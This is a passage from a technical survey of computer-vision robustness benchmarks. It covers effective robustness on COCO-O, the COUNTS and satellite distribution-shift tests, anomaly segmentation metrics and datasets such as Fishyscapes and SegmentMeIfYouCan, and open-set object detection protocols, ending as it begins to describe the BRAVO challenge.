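To get the expected score, Mao and colleagues took 11 classic detectors, plotted COCO-O mAP against COCO mAP, and fitted a straight line. Its slope was 0.45, so for every extra point on COCO, these detectors gained a little under half a point on COCO-O. The effective robustness (ER) of a detector f is then

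ER(f) = mAP_COCO-O(f) − 0.45 × mAP_COCO(f)

For Faster R-CNN, the expected score is 0.45 × 37.4, or 16.8. It scored 16.4, so its effective robustness is about −0.4. DETR's expected score is 0.45 × 42.0, or 18.9, and it scored 17.1, so its effective robustness is −1.8. DETR did better on COCO-O but has lower effective robustness because it fell further below the score expected from its COCO result.

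The formula has no constant term, so it can be rewritten as

ER(f) = mAP_COCO(f) × (share of the COCO score kept − 0.45)

The share of its COCO score that a detector keeps is the same quantity as the relative performance under corruption (rPC) from the corruption benchmarks. Effective robustness is positive if that share is above 45%. Like rPC, effective robustness can therefore make a poor detector look as good as a much better one. YOLACT, a fast segmentation model, scored 30.4 on COCO and 16.8 on COCO-O, while HTC with an HRNet backbone scored 46.4 and 24.0. Both have an effective robustness of about +3.1, even though HTC is the much better detector on both test sets.

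The result also depends on the 11 detectors used to fit the line. With a slope of 0.43, Faster R-CNN would have an effective robustness of +0.3 and DETR −1.0. Faster R-CNN would still score higher, as it would with any slope above about 0.15. But its value is so close to zero that a slightly different choice of detectors can change the sign, so we can't conclude much from whether it is positive or negative.

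A bigger problem is that the line has to be extrapolated a long way to reach strong detectors. Most of the older convolutional detectors in the study score between 30 and 43 on COCO, while the best detectors score in the upper fifties and sixties. The true relationship can't follow the line all the way, because a perfect detector would score 100 on both test sets and the line predicts only 45 on COCO-O. If the relationship bends upwards before that point, strong detectors will have positive effective robustness even if they aren't unusually robust. The results are consistent with such a bend. Detectors trained without additional data have effective robustness near zero when they score around 40 on COCO, and mostly between +4 and +8 when they score above 53.

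Comparing detectors with nearly equal COCO scores avoids the problem, because the line then has little effect on the comparison. "Additional data" in the table means data beyond COCO and ImageNet-1K, the standard set of about a million labelled photographs used to train backbones.

| Detector | Additional data | COCO | COCO-O | Expected | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX-X | no | 51.1 | 30.3 | 23.0 | +7.3 |
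| GLIP-L | yes | 51.4 | 48.0 | 23.1 | +24.9 |
| ViTDet-H | no | 58.7 | 34.3 | 26.4 | +7.9 |
| DINO | yes | 58.5 | 42.1 | 26.3 | +15.8 |
| EVA | yes | 64.2 | 57.8 | 28.9 | +28.9 |

GLIP-L, which was trained on images paired with text, scores about the same as YOLOX-X on COCO and almost 18 points more on COCO-O. Because their COCO scores are so close, no choice of slope could explain that gap. The detectors differ in design as well as in training data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the data. But Mao and colleagues compared 53 strong detectors and found that all those trained without additional data degraded badly on COCO-O, and none ranked in the top ten for effective robustness.

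### Backbones, heads and the puzzle of DETR

To find out which parts of a detector matter, the same team started with a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and changed one component at a time. Replacing the backbone with PVTv2-B2, a transformer, raised the COCO score by 8.2 points and the COCO-O score by 8.5. Switching to Cascade R-CNN's more elaborate head raised them by 2.9 and 1.8. Changing the neck, which combines the backbone's features at different scales, had little effect, and one version, NAS-FPN, raised the COCO score slightly but lowered the COCO-O score from 16.4 to 15.1. RetinaNet, a simpler detector, showed a similar pattern. These results agree with what Michaelis and colleagues found on synthetic corruptions four years earlier.

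The better backbone, PVTv2-B2, improved Faster R-CNN by almost 13 points in bad weather and on paintings, but by only 3 on tattoos.

DETR's poor result is consistent with the finding, here and in DetecBench, that transformer backbones hold up better. DETR has an ordinary convolutional backbone, and its transformer works on the features that the backbone produces. PVTv2-B2 is a transformer backbone, so it produces the features itself.

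Mao and colleagues suggest two reasons for DETR's weakness. Older detectors search for objects from a hand-designed grid of starting boxes, whereas DETR learns where to search from the training images. DETR also learns to assign exactly one prediction to each object, while older detectors assign several and then remove the duplicates. Either learned behaviour may transfer badly from COCO photographs to sketches. They tested neither explanation and describe the cause as unsolved.

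Their own results show that some later descendants of DETR don't share this weakness. Two of them, H-Deformable-DETR and DINO, scored 41.4 and 42.1 on COCO-O, while two detectors of other designs, DyHead and CBNetV2, scored 35.3 and 39.0. All four used a large transformer backbone, Swin-L, and additional data, but that data may have differed, so the scores don't prove that the DETR family is better. Still, results from versions with a ResNet-50 are too narrow to support the general conclusion that detection transformers are fragile.

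Pre-training, the training a network receives before it learns the actual task, also made a difference. The figures below are all for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Pre-training | COCO | COCO-O | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but longer training on COCO | 37.2 | 16.1 | −0.7 |
| Backbone on ImageNet-1K | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.4 |
| Backbone on ImageNet-1K, improved procedure | 40.8 | 19.0 | +0.6 |
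| Backbone on ImageNet-1K without labels (SwAV) | 38.6 | 15.5 | −1.9 |
| Backbone on ImageNet-21K | 38.9 | 18.7 | +1.2 |
| Whole detector on Objects365 | 42.1 | 19.3 | +0.3 |

Ordinary ImageNet-1K pre-training barely helped compared with none. ImageNet-21K, a much larger and more varied version, raised the COCO-O score by 2.3 points and the COCO score by 1.5. Objects365, a large detection dataset, raised the COCO-O score by 2.9 points and the COCO score by 4.7. Plausibly, more labelled boxes mostly improve a detector on pictures like COCO's, and variety helps more when the pictures change.

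Some training methods improved robustness without new photographs. Training on the repainted images that Michaelis and colleagues used against corruption raised Faster R-CNN's COCO-O score from 16.4 to 20.4, but lowered its COCO score by 1.3 points. RobustDet, a defence against adversarial attacks, lowered the COCO-O score of the detector it protected from 18.7 to 13.7, which is another reason not to treat resistance to attacks as a sign of general robustness. Longer training on COCO raised the COCO score without making the detectors more robust.

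### Choosing the shift in advance

COCO-O has no training images, so a researcher who uses it to test a detector in unfamiliar settings has to assume that the detector didn't see those settings in training. *COUNTS* (2025) gives researchers more control over which settings a detector trains on, because it supplies training and test images for each of 14 domains. Most of these are backgrounds, such as snow, sand, street, water, grass, sky and indoor scenes. The others are dim light, occlusion (the main object is partly hidden), paintings and handmade objects. The dataset has 222,234 images of 35 classes, with 1,196,114 bounding boxes.

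The researchers started with public collections of captioned images, including Open Images, Visual Genome and Flickr30K, and picked out more than 5 million images that seemed to fit a domain. Two annotators then independently checked each image and kept it only if they agreed on the domain. Software had drawn many of the original boxes, and some were missing or wrong. The researchers found that these errors did little harm in training but made test results unreliable, so annotators redrew the boxes in the 23,000 validation and test images.

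The counts for each domain add up to 246,983 images and about 1.48 million boxes, more than the dataset's totals. The most likely reason is that some images are counted in two domains, since street scenes often include sky. The published description doesn't confirm this or rule it out.

For the main test, the researchers train detectors on eight domains and test them on the other six. The scores below are mAP out of 100. "Seen domains" is the validation score. Some of the paper's averages don't match the scores beside them, so the last column gives the plain mean of the six test-domain scores.

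| Detector | Seen domains | Sky | Occlusion | Grass | Water | Dim | Handmade | Mean of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 27.9 | 17.8 | 13.9 | 15.6 | 10.3 | 14.0 | 13.4 | 14.2 |
| RetinaNet | 33.1 | 19.9 | 18.9 | 16.6 | 10.8 | 17.9 | 14.9 | 16.5 |
| DETR | 34.8 | 21.1 | 18.3 | 18.5 | 12.1 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 17.8 |
| DINO | 38.4 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 22.9 | 16.9 | 21.2 | 18.1 | 21.5 |

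The "DINO" in this table is probably a method for training networks without labels, as *COUNTS* describes it, and not the detector of the same name in the previous tables.

On COUNTS, DETR beats Faster R-CNN in all six unseen domains. Both models score 51% as high on unseen domains as on seen ones, so they are equally fragile by that measure. DETR's weakness on COCO-O came mostly from sketches, cartoons and handicrafts, whereas COUNTS mainly tests new backgrounds and lighting.

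The results on components also differ from those on COCO-O. In Faster R-CNN, the PVTv2-B2 backbone raised the score on unseen domains by less than one point, while the SABL head raised it by about three. The researchers conclude that improving the head may be the better strategy. But SABL seems to improve the detector in general, since it also raised the score on seen domains, from 27.9 to 34.7, and the detector still kept about half of its seen-domain score on unseen domains.

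The evidence on pre-training in this study is weaker still. The study reports no significant improvement from more pre-training data, but its scores for Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet after ImageNet-21K pre-training are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error. It also credits an improved training procedure with a gain of 2.7 points, but the scores for the separate domains give a gain of about one point. For now, COCO-O is the better source on pre-training.

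The "unseen" domains are also partly familiar to the detectors. Training images of streets and rooms surely contain people who hide other people, even though the annotators didn't classify those images as occlusion. The detectors also started from ImageNet weights, so their backbones had already learned from photographs containing grass, water and sky.

### Satellite images of other climates and disasters

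COCO-O and COUNTS scores are compared across different sets of images, and the second set may simply be harder. An object in the water domain, for instance, may be half under the surface, which would make it hard to detect even after training on many such images. A better comparison keeps the test images fixed and changes the training images, as Sakaridis and colleagues did with ACDC. Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025) made this comparison for aid and disaster work in *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*. They questioned the practical reason for training a detector on sketches and testing it on paintings, and wanted to test shifts that people would face in practice.

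Three datasets were built from public satellite images. The first uses each image's coordinates to sort it into a tropical, dry or temperate climate zone, and keeps the 16 object classes with at least 30 examples in every zone. The second contains buildings after floods in India and the United States, and the third contains buildings after hurricanes Florence, Michael, Harvey and Matthew. In these two, the detector has to find each building and tell whether it is damaged. The original labels had four levels of damage, but some were rare, so the datasets merge them into "damaged" and "no damage".

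Six detectors were each trained on one domain at a time. For each test set, the table compares a detector trained on the same domain ("seen") with the average for detectors of the same type, each trained on one of the other domains ("unseen"). Grounding DINO detects objects from text descriptions.

| Test images | Faster R-CNN, seen | Faster R-CNN, unseen | Grounding DINO, seen | Grounding DINO, unseen |
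|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical zone | 7.2 | 3.9 | 12.9 | 7.5 |
| Dry zone | 7.5 | 6.0 | 10.8 | 10.0 |
| Temperate zone | 7.7 | 3.4 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| Floods, India | 4.5 | 1.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Floods, US | 25.5 | 1.8 | 31.3 | 10.8 |
| Hurricane Florence | 34.5 | 8.6 | 39.3 | 17.4 |
| Hurricane Harvey | 25.1 | 3.7 | 31.0 | 7.7 |
| Hurricane Matthew | 1.5 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

Faster R-CNN scored 25.5 on American floods when trained on American floods, but only 1.8 when trained on Indian ones, a drop of 93%. The test images were the same, so the difference must come from training. Based on these scores, a relief agency would get very little use from a detector trained on an earlier disaster elsewhere.

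Grounding DINO's score drops by only 7% on the dry zone, but this may be partly because the detector trained there had too little to learn from. The dry zone's training set contains 43,000 objects, while the other two zones have more than 115,000 each. On Hurricane Matthew, even detectors trained on it score very low, so a drop from 1.5 to 0.3 doesn't mean much. Al-Emadi and colleagues suspect that wrong labels and class imbalance cause the low scores.

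Hurricanes also differ in how much they destroy. In the training data, 82% of the buildings from Matthew are damaged, compared with 21% from Florence, so the mix of labels changes along with the appearance of the images. Average precision is sensitive to that mix, because the same rate of false alarms lowers precision more when the class is rare. Part of the drop in average precision could therefore occur even if every damaged roof looked the same in both places.

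The percentage drop has the weakness of the other relative scores. In the tropical zone, GLIP has the smallest drop, 36%, but Grounding DINO finds more objects whether it has seen the zone or not. The team therefore also reports the harmonic mean of the two scores,

H = 2 × mAP_seen × mAP_unseen / (mAP_seen + mAP_unseen)

which is high only if both scores are high. Grounding DINO gets 9.5 and GLIP 7.6. For Faster R-CNN on American floods, the ordinary average of 25.5 and 1.8 would be 13.7, but the harmonic mean is 3.4.

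Training on several domains at once helped almost everywhere. Training Grounding DINO on the other two climate zones together raised its score on the temperate zone from 7.1 to 9.3. Training GLIP on the other three hurricanes raised its score on Hurricane Florence from 19.0 to 30.7. Al-Emadi and colleagues credit the variety of the training data. They may be right, but pooling the domains also gives the detector more images. Separating the two effects would require training on the same number of objects from one domain and from several.

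### When the training data may contain the test

Grounding DINO and GLIP perform best in these tests, and detectors trained on additional data also lead on COCO-O. GLIP-L keeps 93% of its COCO score there and EVA keeps 90%, compared with 44% for Faster R-CNN. Mao and colleagues warn that the leading detectors may do well because their training data included such images.

The way COCO-O was collected makes this a serious possibility, because its pictures came from search engine results for phrases like "sketch dog". Large pre-training sets also contain captioned pictures from the web, probably including sketches of dogs. *LLMDet* (2025), which reports COCO-O results for a newer detector of this type, lists the training data of several others. GLIP's training data includes Cap4M, a set of captioned images, and a detector called OWL-ST was trained on a very large web collection. Training sets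 also overlap. LLMDet further trains an existing detector on a new dataset, and many of the images in that dataset were already in the detector's earlier training data.

A detector's pre-training set might contain the test images themselves, or only other sketches. If the set is public, it is fairly easy to search it for the 6,782 test images, leave any matches out of the test, and score the detector again on the rest. Testing the effect of other sketches takes much more compute, because it requires training two new models, one without any sketches and one without an equal number of ordinary photographs. If only the model trained without sketches does badly on them, the original detector learned about sketches from examples. If both do well, something the model learned from photographs must carry over to sketches.

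Without such an experiment, a high COCO-O score could mean either that the detector works on unfamiliar kinds of images or that it saw similar images in training. A company that needs to find objects in cartoons can be satisfied with a score of 57.8 in either case. But the score is poor evidence that the detector will work on a kind of image missing from its training data, such as pictures from a new type of sensor. COCO-O is out of distribution for a detector trained only on COCO photographs, but it may not be for a model that learned from a large part of the web.

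The satellite results tentatively support the explanation that pre-training helps mainly with the kinds of images it contains. GLIP loses 7% of its score between COCO and COCO-O, but 61% on American floods when its satellite training covers only Indian floods. Photographs of flooded suburbs from above are presumably much rarer on the web than cartoons. The comparison doesn't prove the explanation, because the two tests differ in too many other ways, including the version of GLIP and the training it received before each test.

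Developers of multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, often don't disclose the training data. *COUNTS* therefore includes a separate test for these models. Users often give such a model a few worked examples in the prompt, and the test defines the shift as the difference between those examples and the test image. In one task, the model sees an object in a red box and has to choose its class from a list. The examples come either from the same domain as the test image or from another one.

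| Model | No examples | Two examples, same domain | Two examples, other domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 65.4% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 59.1% | 68.9% | 34.6% |

Examples from the same domain helped Gemini 1.5 Flash but made no real difference to GPT-4o. Unsuitable examples hurt both models, and Gemini did far worse with them than with no examples. When asked for box coordinates, both models did very poorly, with an mAP of about 10 out of 100 at best. These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

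The numbers are also less precise than they look. Many of the accuracies for individual domains and object sizes are exact multiples of one seventh or one ninth, which suggests that each is based on only seven or nine questions. The large drop for Gemini is probably real, since it appears in several domains, but the smaller differences may be noise. The test also has a narrower scope than COCO-O was designed for. It measures whether misleading examples reduce a model's accuracy, and the model may already have seen thousands of images like the test image.

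*OODBench* (2026), another benchmark for vision-language models, automatically divides data into in-distribution and out-of-distribution parts, so new sources can be added with little human work. *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2024) tests detectors under different background conditions by pairing COCO-O with COCO-DC, a set of 1,127 images from COCO's validation data in which objects stand out clearly from their backgrounds.

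Open-vocabulary detectors look for whatever class a user types in, so a sofa on the road is no longer an unknown class once someone types "sofa". *ODOV* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests such detectors on OD-LVIS, a dataset where the classes and the domains change together. Real deployments often combine the two shifts, but the score on such a test can't separate their effects.

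## Detecting unknown objects: anomaly segmentation and unknown-object detection

A segmentation model trained on the 19 Cityscapes classes has to assign each pixel of a sofa on a foggy road to one of those classes. To flag the sofa as unknown, it needs a second output, an anomaly score for each pixel. Tests of this ability use simpler labels than tests of accuracy do. Annotators mark each pixel as known or unknown, or as void if neither label clearly fits, and void pixels are excluded from scoring.

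### From class probabilities to an anomaly score

For each pixel, a segmentation network produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest anomaly score is one minus the highest of these probabilities:

a = 1 − max_c p_c

Suppose a pixel on the nearest car gets a probability of 0.97 for "car", so its anomaly score is 0.03. A pixel on the sofa gets 0.55 for "car", 0.25 for "person" and 0.20 for "road", so its score is 0.45. With a threshold of 0.3, the system flags the sofa pixel but not the car pixel.

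This fails when the network confidently classifies an object that was absent from its training data. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a street scene in which a leading segmentation model labels a tiger as a person with high confidence. A probability of 0.98 for "person" would give the tiger an anomaly score of 0.02, which is lower than the car's.

Many alternatives use information that the simple score discards. The entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p_c ln p_c, depends on every class. A pixel with 0.5 for "car" and 0.5 for "person" has an entropy of 0.69. A pixel with 0.5 for "car" and 0.1 for each of five other classes has an entropy of 1.50, although its highest probability is the same.

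The softmax function also discards the overall size of the logits. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 at one pixel produce the same probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0 at another. The simple anomaly score, one minus the highest probability, is therefore 0.33 for both pixels, even though the first has much larger logits for the known classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, used the highest logit instead, with a low value indicating an anomaly. This score beat earlier methods on all their large-scale tasks, including segmentation.

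Bayesian methods run the network several times with random parts of it switched off and compare the outputs. Suppose one run gives "car" a probability of 1 and the next gives "person" a probability of 1. The average gives each class a probability of 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69, while each run alone has an entropy of zero. The difference, 0.69, measures how much the runs disagree. If both runs give each class 0.5, the difference is zero, and the pixel may simply lie on the border between a car and a person.

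Other methods measure how far a pixel's features lie from those of the training images, for example by the distance to the nearest neighbours. Some methods rebuild the image with a generative model, which should reproduce familiar objects better than unknown ones, and look for places where the copy differs from the original. Developers can also train a model on examples of unknown objects, but then it may learn to recognise only those examples.

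### Scoring rare pixels

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pixels of sofa and 100,000 pixels of known classes. Lowering the threshold flags more of both:

| Threshold | Sofa pixels flagged | Known pixels flagged | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.2% |
| 0.4 | 950 | 8,550 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 8.55% |
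| 0.1 | 1,000 | 49,000 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 49% |

Average precision (AP) for the anomaly class is computed as it is for boxes, but over pixels. With these four thresholds it is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.76. The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is the share of known pixels that the system wrongly flags when its threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the unknown ones. Here it is 8.55%. Known pixels outnumber sofa pixels by 100 to 1, so even this low rate means that nine out of ten pixels flagged at that threshold are false alarms.

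A third common score, AUROC, is the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a random unknown pixel has a higher anomaly score than a random known one. In this example AUROC is about 0.98, which looks nearly perfect. Blum and colleagues consider AUROC unsuitable when unknown pixels are so rare, so Fishyscapes ranks methods by AP. Fishyscapes also reports FPR95 because a safety-critical system has to work at high recall.

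All three scores count pixels, so large objects dominate them, as they do in mIoU. If the unknown pixels come from one sofa of 9,900 pixels and ten bricks of 10 pixels each, a model that flags only the sofa has a recall of 99%.

Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, therefore also score each connected region of unknown pixels as a single object, whatever its size. Ordinary IoU can score a correct detection too low when objects lie close together. Suppose two 100-pixel crates on the road are separated by 2 pixels, and the model flags a single 202-pixel region covering both. The IoU for the first crate is 100/202, or 0.50, although the model has found both crates. The adjusted version, sIoU, doesn't penalise a prediction for covering another labelled object, so it leaves the second crate out of the union and gives 100/102, or 0.98. Chan and colleagues argue that finding all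 the anomalous regions matters more for an automated car than separating one object from the next.

A method's ranking depends on the score used. ContMAV, from *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024), ranked first on the SegmentMeIfYouCan leaderboard that year for FPR95 and two of the object-level scores, but fourth for AP and sixth for sIoU, which measures how well predictions cover the objects. A method described only as "first on SegmentMeIfYouCan" may therefore not be the best at covering the objects it finds.

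### What counts as unknown on the road

Fishyscapes has three parts. For Fishyscapes Static, Blum and colleagues cut objects out of Pascal VOC photographs and pasted them into Cityscapes street scenes. They used 12 classes that Cityscapes doesn't contain, such as cows, boats and sofas. They chose sizes and positions at random, but favored the lower half of the image for mammals and the upper half for birds. They released 30 of these images for tuning and kept another 1,000 hidden for testing.

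Fishyscapes Web is meant to reveal overfitting. If researchers know both the ordinary images and the unknown objects, they can train a classifier to separate those two collections, and its score will look like a general ability to spot anomalies. Blum and colleagues therefore planned to collect new objects from the web every three months and paste them into the street scenes. Participants submit a program rather than predictions, so the organisers can run old methods on images created after those methods were developed.

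Pasted objects can have telltale edges, so a method might detect the editing rather than the object. Fishyscapes Lost & Found instead contains real photographs of small hazards on German streets and car parks, taken from the older LostAndFound dataset. That dataset counted children and bicycles as hazards, but both belong to Cityscapes classes, so Blum and colleagues removed those scenes. They also added labels for the background. The new labels mark where the hazards are but don't record the properties needed to define a failure slice.

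SegmentMeIfYouCan, by Chan and colleagues, uses only real photographs and has two test sets with different definitions of an anomaly. RoadAnomaly21 consists of street scenes from the web, and its anomalies are objects that fit none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, so a car in a new colour doesn't count. Mountains, water and street lights fit none of the classes, but they are labelled void because they aren't the anomalies of interest.

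RoadObstacle21 avoids some hard decisions about classes, such as whether a van is a car. Anything on the road and surrounded by it is labelled an obstacle, and everything outside the road is void. A bicycle lying on the road would therefore be an obstacle, although it would be a known object in RoadAnomaly21. In practice the two datasets differ less than this suggests, because Chan and colleagues chose obstacles that also count as anomalies, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps.

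The table compares these two sets with the LostAndFound test set and BDD-Anomaly, an older set of driving scenes. The last column gives the share of scored pixels that are unknown, calculated from the published percentages.

| Test set | Images | Kinds of unknown object | Separate objects | Unknown share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-Anomaly | 810 | 3 | 1,231 | 1.0% |
| LostAndFound | 1,203 | 9 | 1,864 | 0.8% |
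| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 26 | 262 | 14.4% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 31 | 388 | 0.3% |

The older datasets have more images but far fewer kinds of object, because many of their images are frames from the same videos. The share of pixels that belong to unknown objects affects AP, since a model with random scores has an AP about equal to that share. An AP of 0.20 is therefore barely better than chance on RoadAnomaly21 but more than 60 times chance on RoadObstacle21.

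Whether an object is unknown also depends on the training labels. In BDD-Anomaly, bicycles, motorcycles and trains are unknown, but *Open-World Semantic Segmentation* also uses a variant in which bicycles are a known class and stay in the training images.

### Unknown objects in boxes

Object detectors learn to draw boxes around objects of known classes and treat everything else as background. To catch unknown objects, developers usually add a filter that runs after the detector has discarded boxes below a confidence threshold. The filter gives each remaining box an anomaly score and relabels it "unknown" if the score is high.

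The usual test for these filters comes from a 2022 paper on the VOS method. Researchers train a detector on Pascal VOC or on the driving scenes of BDD100K and run it on two sets of images. The first is the ordinary test set, where every box counts as a known object. The second is a selection of COCO or Open Images photographs that supposedly show none of the known classes, so every box there counts as a mistake. The score is the AUROC or FPR95 for separating the two groups of boxes.

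FPR95 means something different here than in Fishyscapes, because the filter now has to keep known objects. Suppose the detector draws 1,000 boxes on the ordinary images and 200 on the others. The filter's threshold is set so that 950 of the 1,000 pass. If 90 of the 200 also pass, the FPR95 is 45%.

This protocol needs no labels for the unknown objects, but it only works if the second set contains no known classes. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) ran a detector with over 500 classes on the 1,852 Open Images photographs in the test and found known objects in 104 of them. If one of those objects is a car and the detector being tested finds it, the protocol counts a correct detection as an error. Known objects account for about 13% of all detections in the set. Wu and colleagues report that the faulty images raise FPR95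 by 9.9 points for detectors trained on VOC and 5.6 points for those trained on BDD100K.

In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) checked the images by eye and found 106 with people or parts of people and 142 with dining tables, which are a VOC class. The original annotators had often labelled only the cutlery and food on the tables, so an automatic search of the labels would have missed those tables.

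The ordinary test sets have the opposite problem. Wu and colleagues estimate that 9% of the VOC images and 17% of the BDD100K images contain an object of an unknown class, such as a camel. If the detector mistakes the camel for a horse and the filter correctly flags it, the protocol counts the flag as an error. The threshold then has to be more lenient to keep 95% of the boxes. The effect is probably smaller than the percentages suggest, because an unknown object affects the test only if the detector draws a box around it.

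They also suggest testing filters with and without unusual members of known classes, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. These outliers often get very high anomaly scores, sometimes higher than those of most real unknown objects. Removing them lowered the FPR95 of a nearest-neighbour filter from 54% to 45%, but this improvement is partly circular because they also used a nearest-neighbour distance to identify the outliers. The result on the complete set is more informative, because a filter that flags an odd-looking bird as unknown has made a mistake that matters in use.

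### Finding the object, or only rejecting a box

Removing known classes from the test images does not fix a more serious fault in the protocol. The protocol scores only the boxes a detector draws, so missing a camel does not lower the detector's score. When Montoya and colleagues took a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K and ran it on the Open Images photographs, it drew no boxes in 59% of them. Published scores for such detectors are therefore based on less than half of the images.

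They cleaned the test sets by hand, added images, and used the labelled boxes of the unknown objects to count what happens to each one. Let TP be the number of unknown objects that the system finds and labels "unknown", M the number that it finds but mistakes for a known class, N the total number of unknown objects, and FP the number of "unknown" boxes that match no labelled unknown object. A box has to reach an IoU of 0.5 to count as finding an object. The three main scores are

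- unknown recall = TP / N
- unknown precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- normalised open-set error (nOSE) = M / N

Suppose there are 100 unknown objects. The detector draws boxes around 30 of them and misses the other 70. The filter labels 20 of those 30 boxes "unknown" and leaves 10 as "car". It also labels 20 boxes on empty background "unknown". Unknown recall is 20%, unknown precision is 50% and nOSE is 10%.

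The table shows some of their results on COCO images. "Near" images contain objects that resemble a VOC class, such as zebras, which resemble horses, and laptops, which resemble televisions. "Far" images contain objects that don't resemble any VOC class. For detectors trained on BDD100K, the images are called "farther" because they are even less like the training data. DDU, LaRD and GEN are filters. The last column is 100% minus unknown recall and nOSE.

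| Detector and filter | Trained on | Test images | AUROC | FPR95 | Unknown recall | nOSE | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR, DDU | BDD100K | farther | 99.1% | 3.5% | 24.7% | 0.6% | 74.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, LaRD | BDD100K | farther | 96.6% | 15.8% | 4.2% | 0.7% | 95.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, GEN | VOC | far | 84.5% | 55.0% | 11.0% | 8.7% | 80.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, GEN | VOC | near | 87.4% | 44.8% | 26.1% | 14.3% | 59.6% |

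The first system finds only a quarter of the unknown objects, even though its AUROC, one of the usual scores, is nearly perfect at 99.1%. The last system finds slightly more, with a much lower AUROC.

A better filter can't recover unknown objects that the detector left without a box, because filters only relabel existing boxes, for example from "car" to "unknown". For every filter that Montoya and colleagues tried on RT-DETR in the "farther" COCO images, unknown recall and nOSE add up to between 25% and 29%. To find more unknown objects, the detector itself has to propose more boxes, for example with a lower confidence threshold. Montoya and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest mAP on known classes, so they did not tune it for finding unknown objects.

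Unknown objects that resemble a known class were easier to find but also easier to mistake for that class. The "near" and "far" results can be compared fairly because the same detectors ran on both sets of images. The "farther" results come from detectors trained on another dataset with other classes, so similarity isn't the only difference.

The new scores depend on complete labels. If the system flags an unknown object that the annotators didn't label, the detection counts as a false positive and lowers unknown precision. AUROC doesn't have this weakness, so Montoya and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of score.

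Wu and colleagues propose retraining detectors on their usual data plus about 2,000 images of objects that resemble the known classes, with those objects treated as background. On two new test sets without known classes, retraining reduced the number of boxes drawn by a YOLO detector trained on BDD100K from 1,367 to 218, and a filter reduced it further to 127. The detector's mAP on known classes fell by only about one point.

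This is a good result if the aim is to stop a detector from reporting cars that aren't there, which can make a vehicle brake unnecessarily. It may make things worse if the aim is to avoid hitting the sofa, because the detector then has to report it. The retraining teaches the detector to draw no box around unfamiliar objects, so nOSE should fall, but unknown recall will probably fall too.

### Cars in fog or the sofa

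Two hypothetical segmentation models make different mistakes on the foggy road. Model A outlines the cars almost perfectly but labels the sofa as road with probability 0.99. Model B labels half the car pixels as building, with high confidence, but gives the sofa a high anomaly score and everything else a low one.

Tests of accuracy under shift and anomaly benchmarks each measure the strength of only one of the two models. Model A does very well on an accuracy test such as ACDC, where the sofa's pixels don't count because it belongs to none of the 19 classes. Model B gets a perfect score on an anomaly benchmark even if it has called a car a building, because the labels record only that the car's pixels are known, so a low anomaly score is correct.

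The two abilities can also interfere with each other, because fog can raise anomaly scores. If fog lowers the probability of "car" for a distant car from 0.97 to 0.50, the car's anomaly score rises from 0.03 to 0.50. The sofa pixel from the earlier example scored 0.45, so any threshold that flags the sofa also flags the car. Feature-based scores have the same weakness, since foggy features may lie far from those of clear training images. Blum and colleagues found that changes in appearance misled both feature-based methods and others.

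Whether a high score on the foggy car is an error depends on what the score is for. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, notes that most research in the field looks for semantic shift and that researchers need to explain why they want to detect a particular shift. The foggy car is a false alarm if a flag means "this object belongs to no known class", but if it means "don't rely on the label here", the flag is useful whenever the label is wrong.

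Benchmarks differ in how they treat known objects whose appearance has changed, for example because of fog or darkness. Fishyscapes Static adds synthetic fog to the known pixels of some images, partly to stop participants from comparing each image with the original Cityscapes photograph. Those pixels are still labelled as known, so a method that reacts to the fog loses points. SegmentMeIfYouCan mostly excludes such cases. Its annotators mark pixels as void if a strong change in appearance makes them ambiguous, and Chan and colleagues left 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather out of their experiments for the same reason. Unlike Fishyscapes, the confidence test in ACDC rewards low confidence where a person could not identify the pixel from the image alone.

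For a driver assistance system, the Fishyscapes rule seems right if the model still labels the foggy car correctly, because constant warnings about ordinary cars would make the flag useless. If the model labels the car as building, a warning would help, but a benchmark with only "known" and "unknown" labels still penalises it. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises older datasets for covering too little of this variety and introduces ComsAmy, a benchmark that combines unknown objects with diverse weather.

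### Scoring both abilities in BRAVO

The BRAVO challenge tested the same models on both abilities. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules and the results of nearly 100 submissions. In the first track, participants could start from a pre-trained network but train only on Cityscapes. In the second, they could use a mix of up to seven driving datasets.

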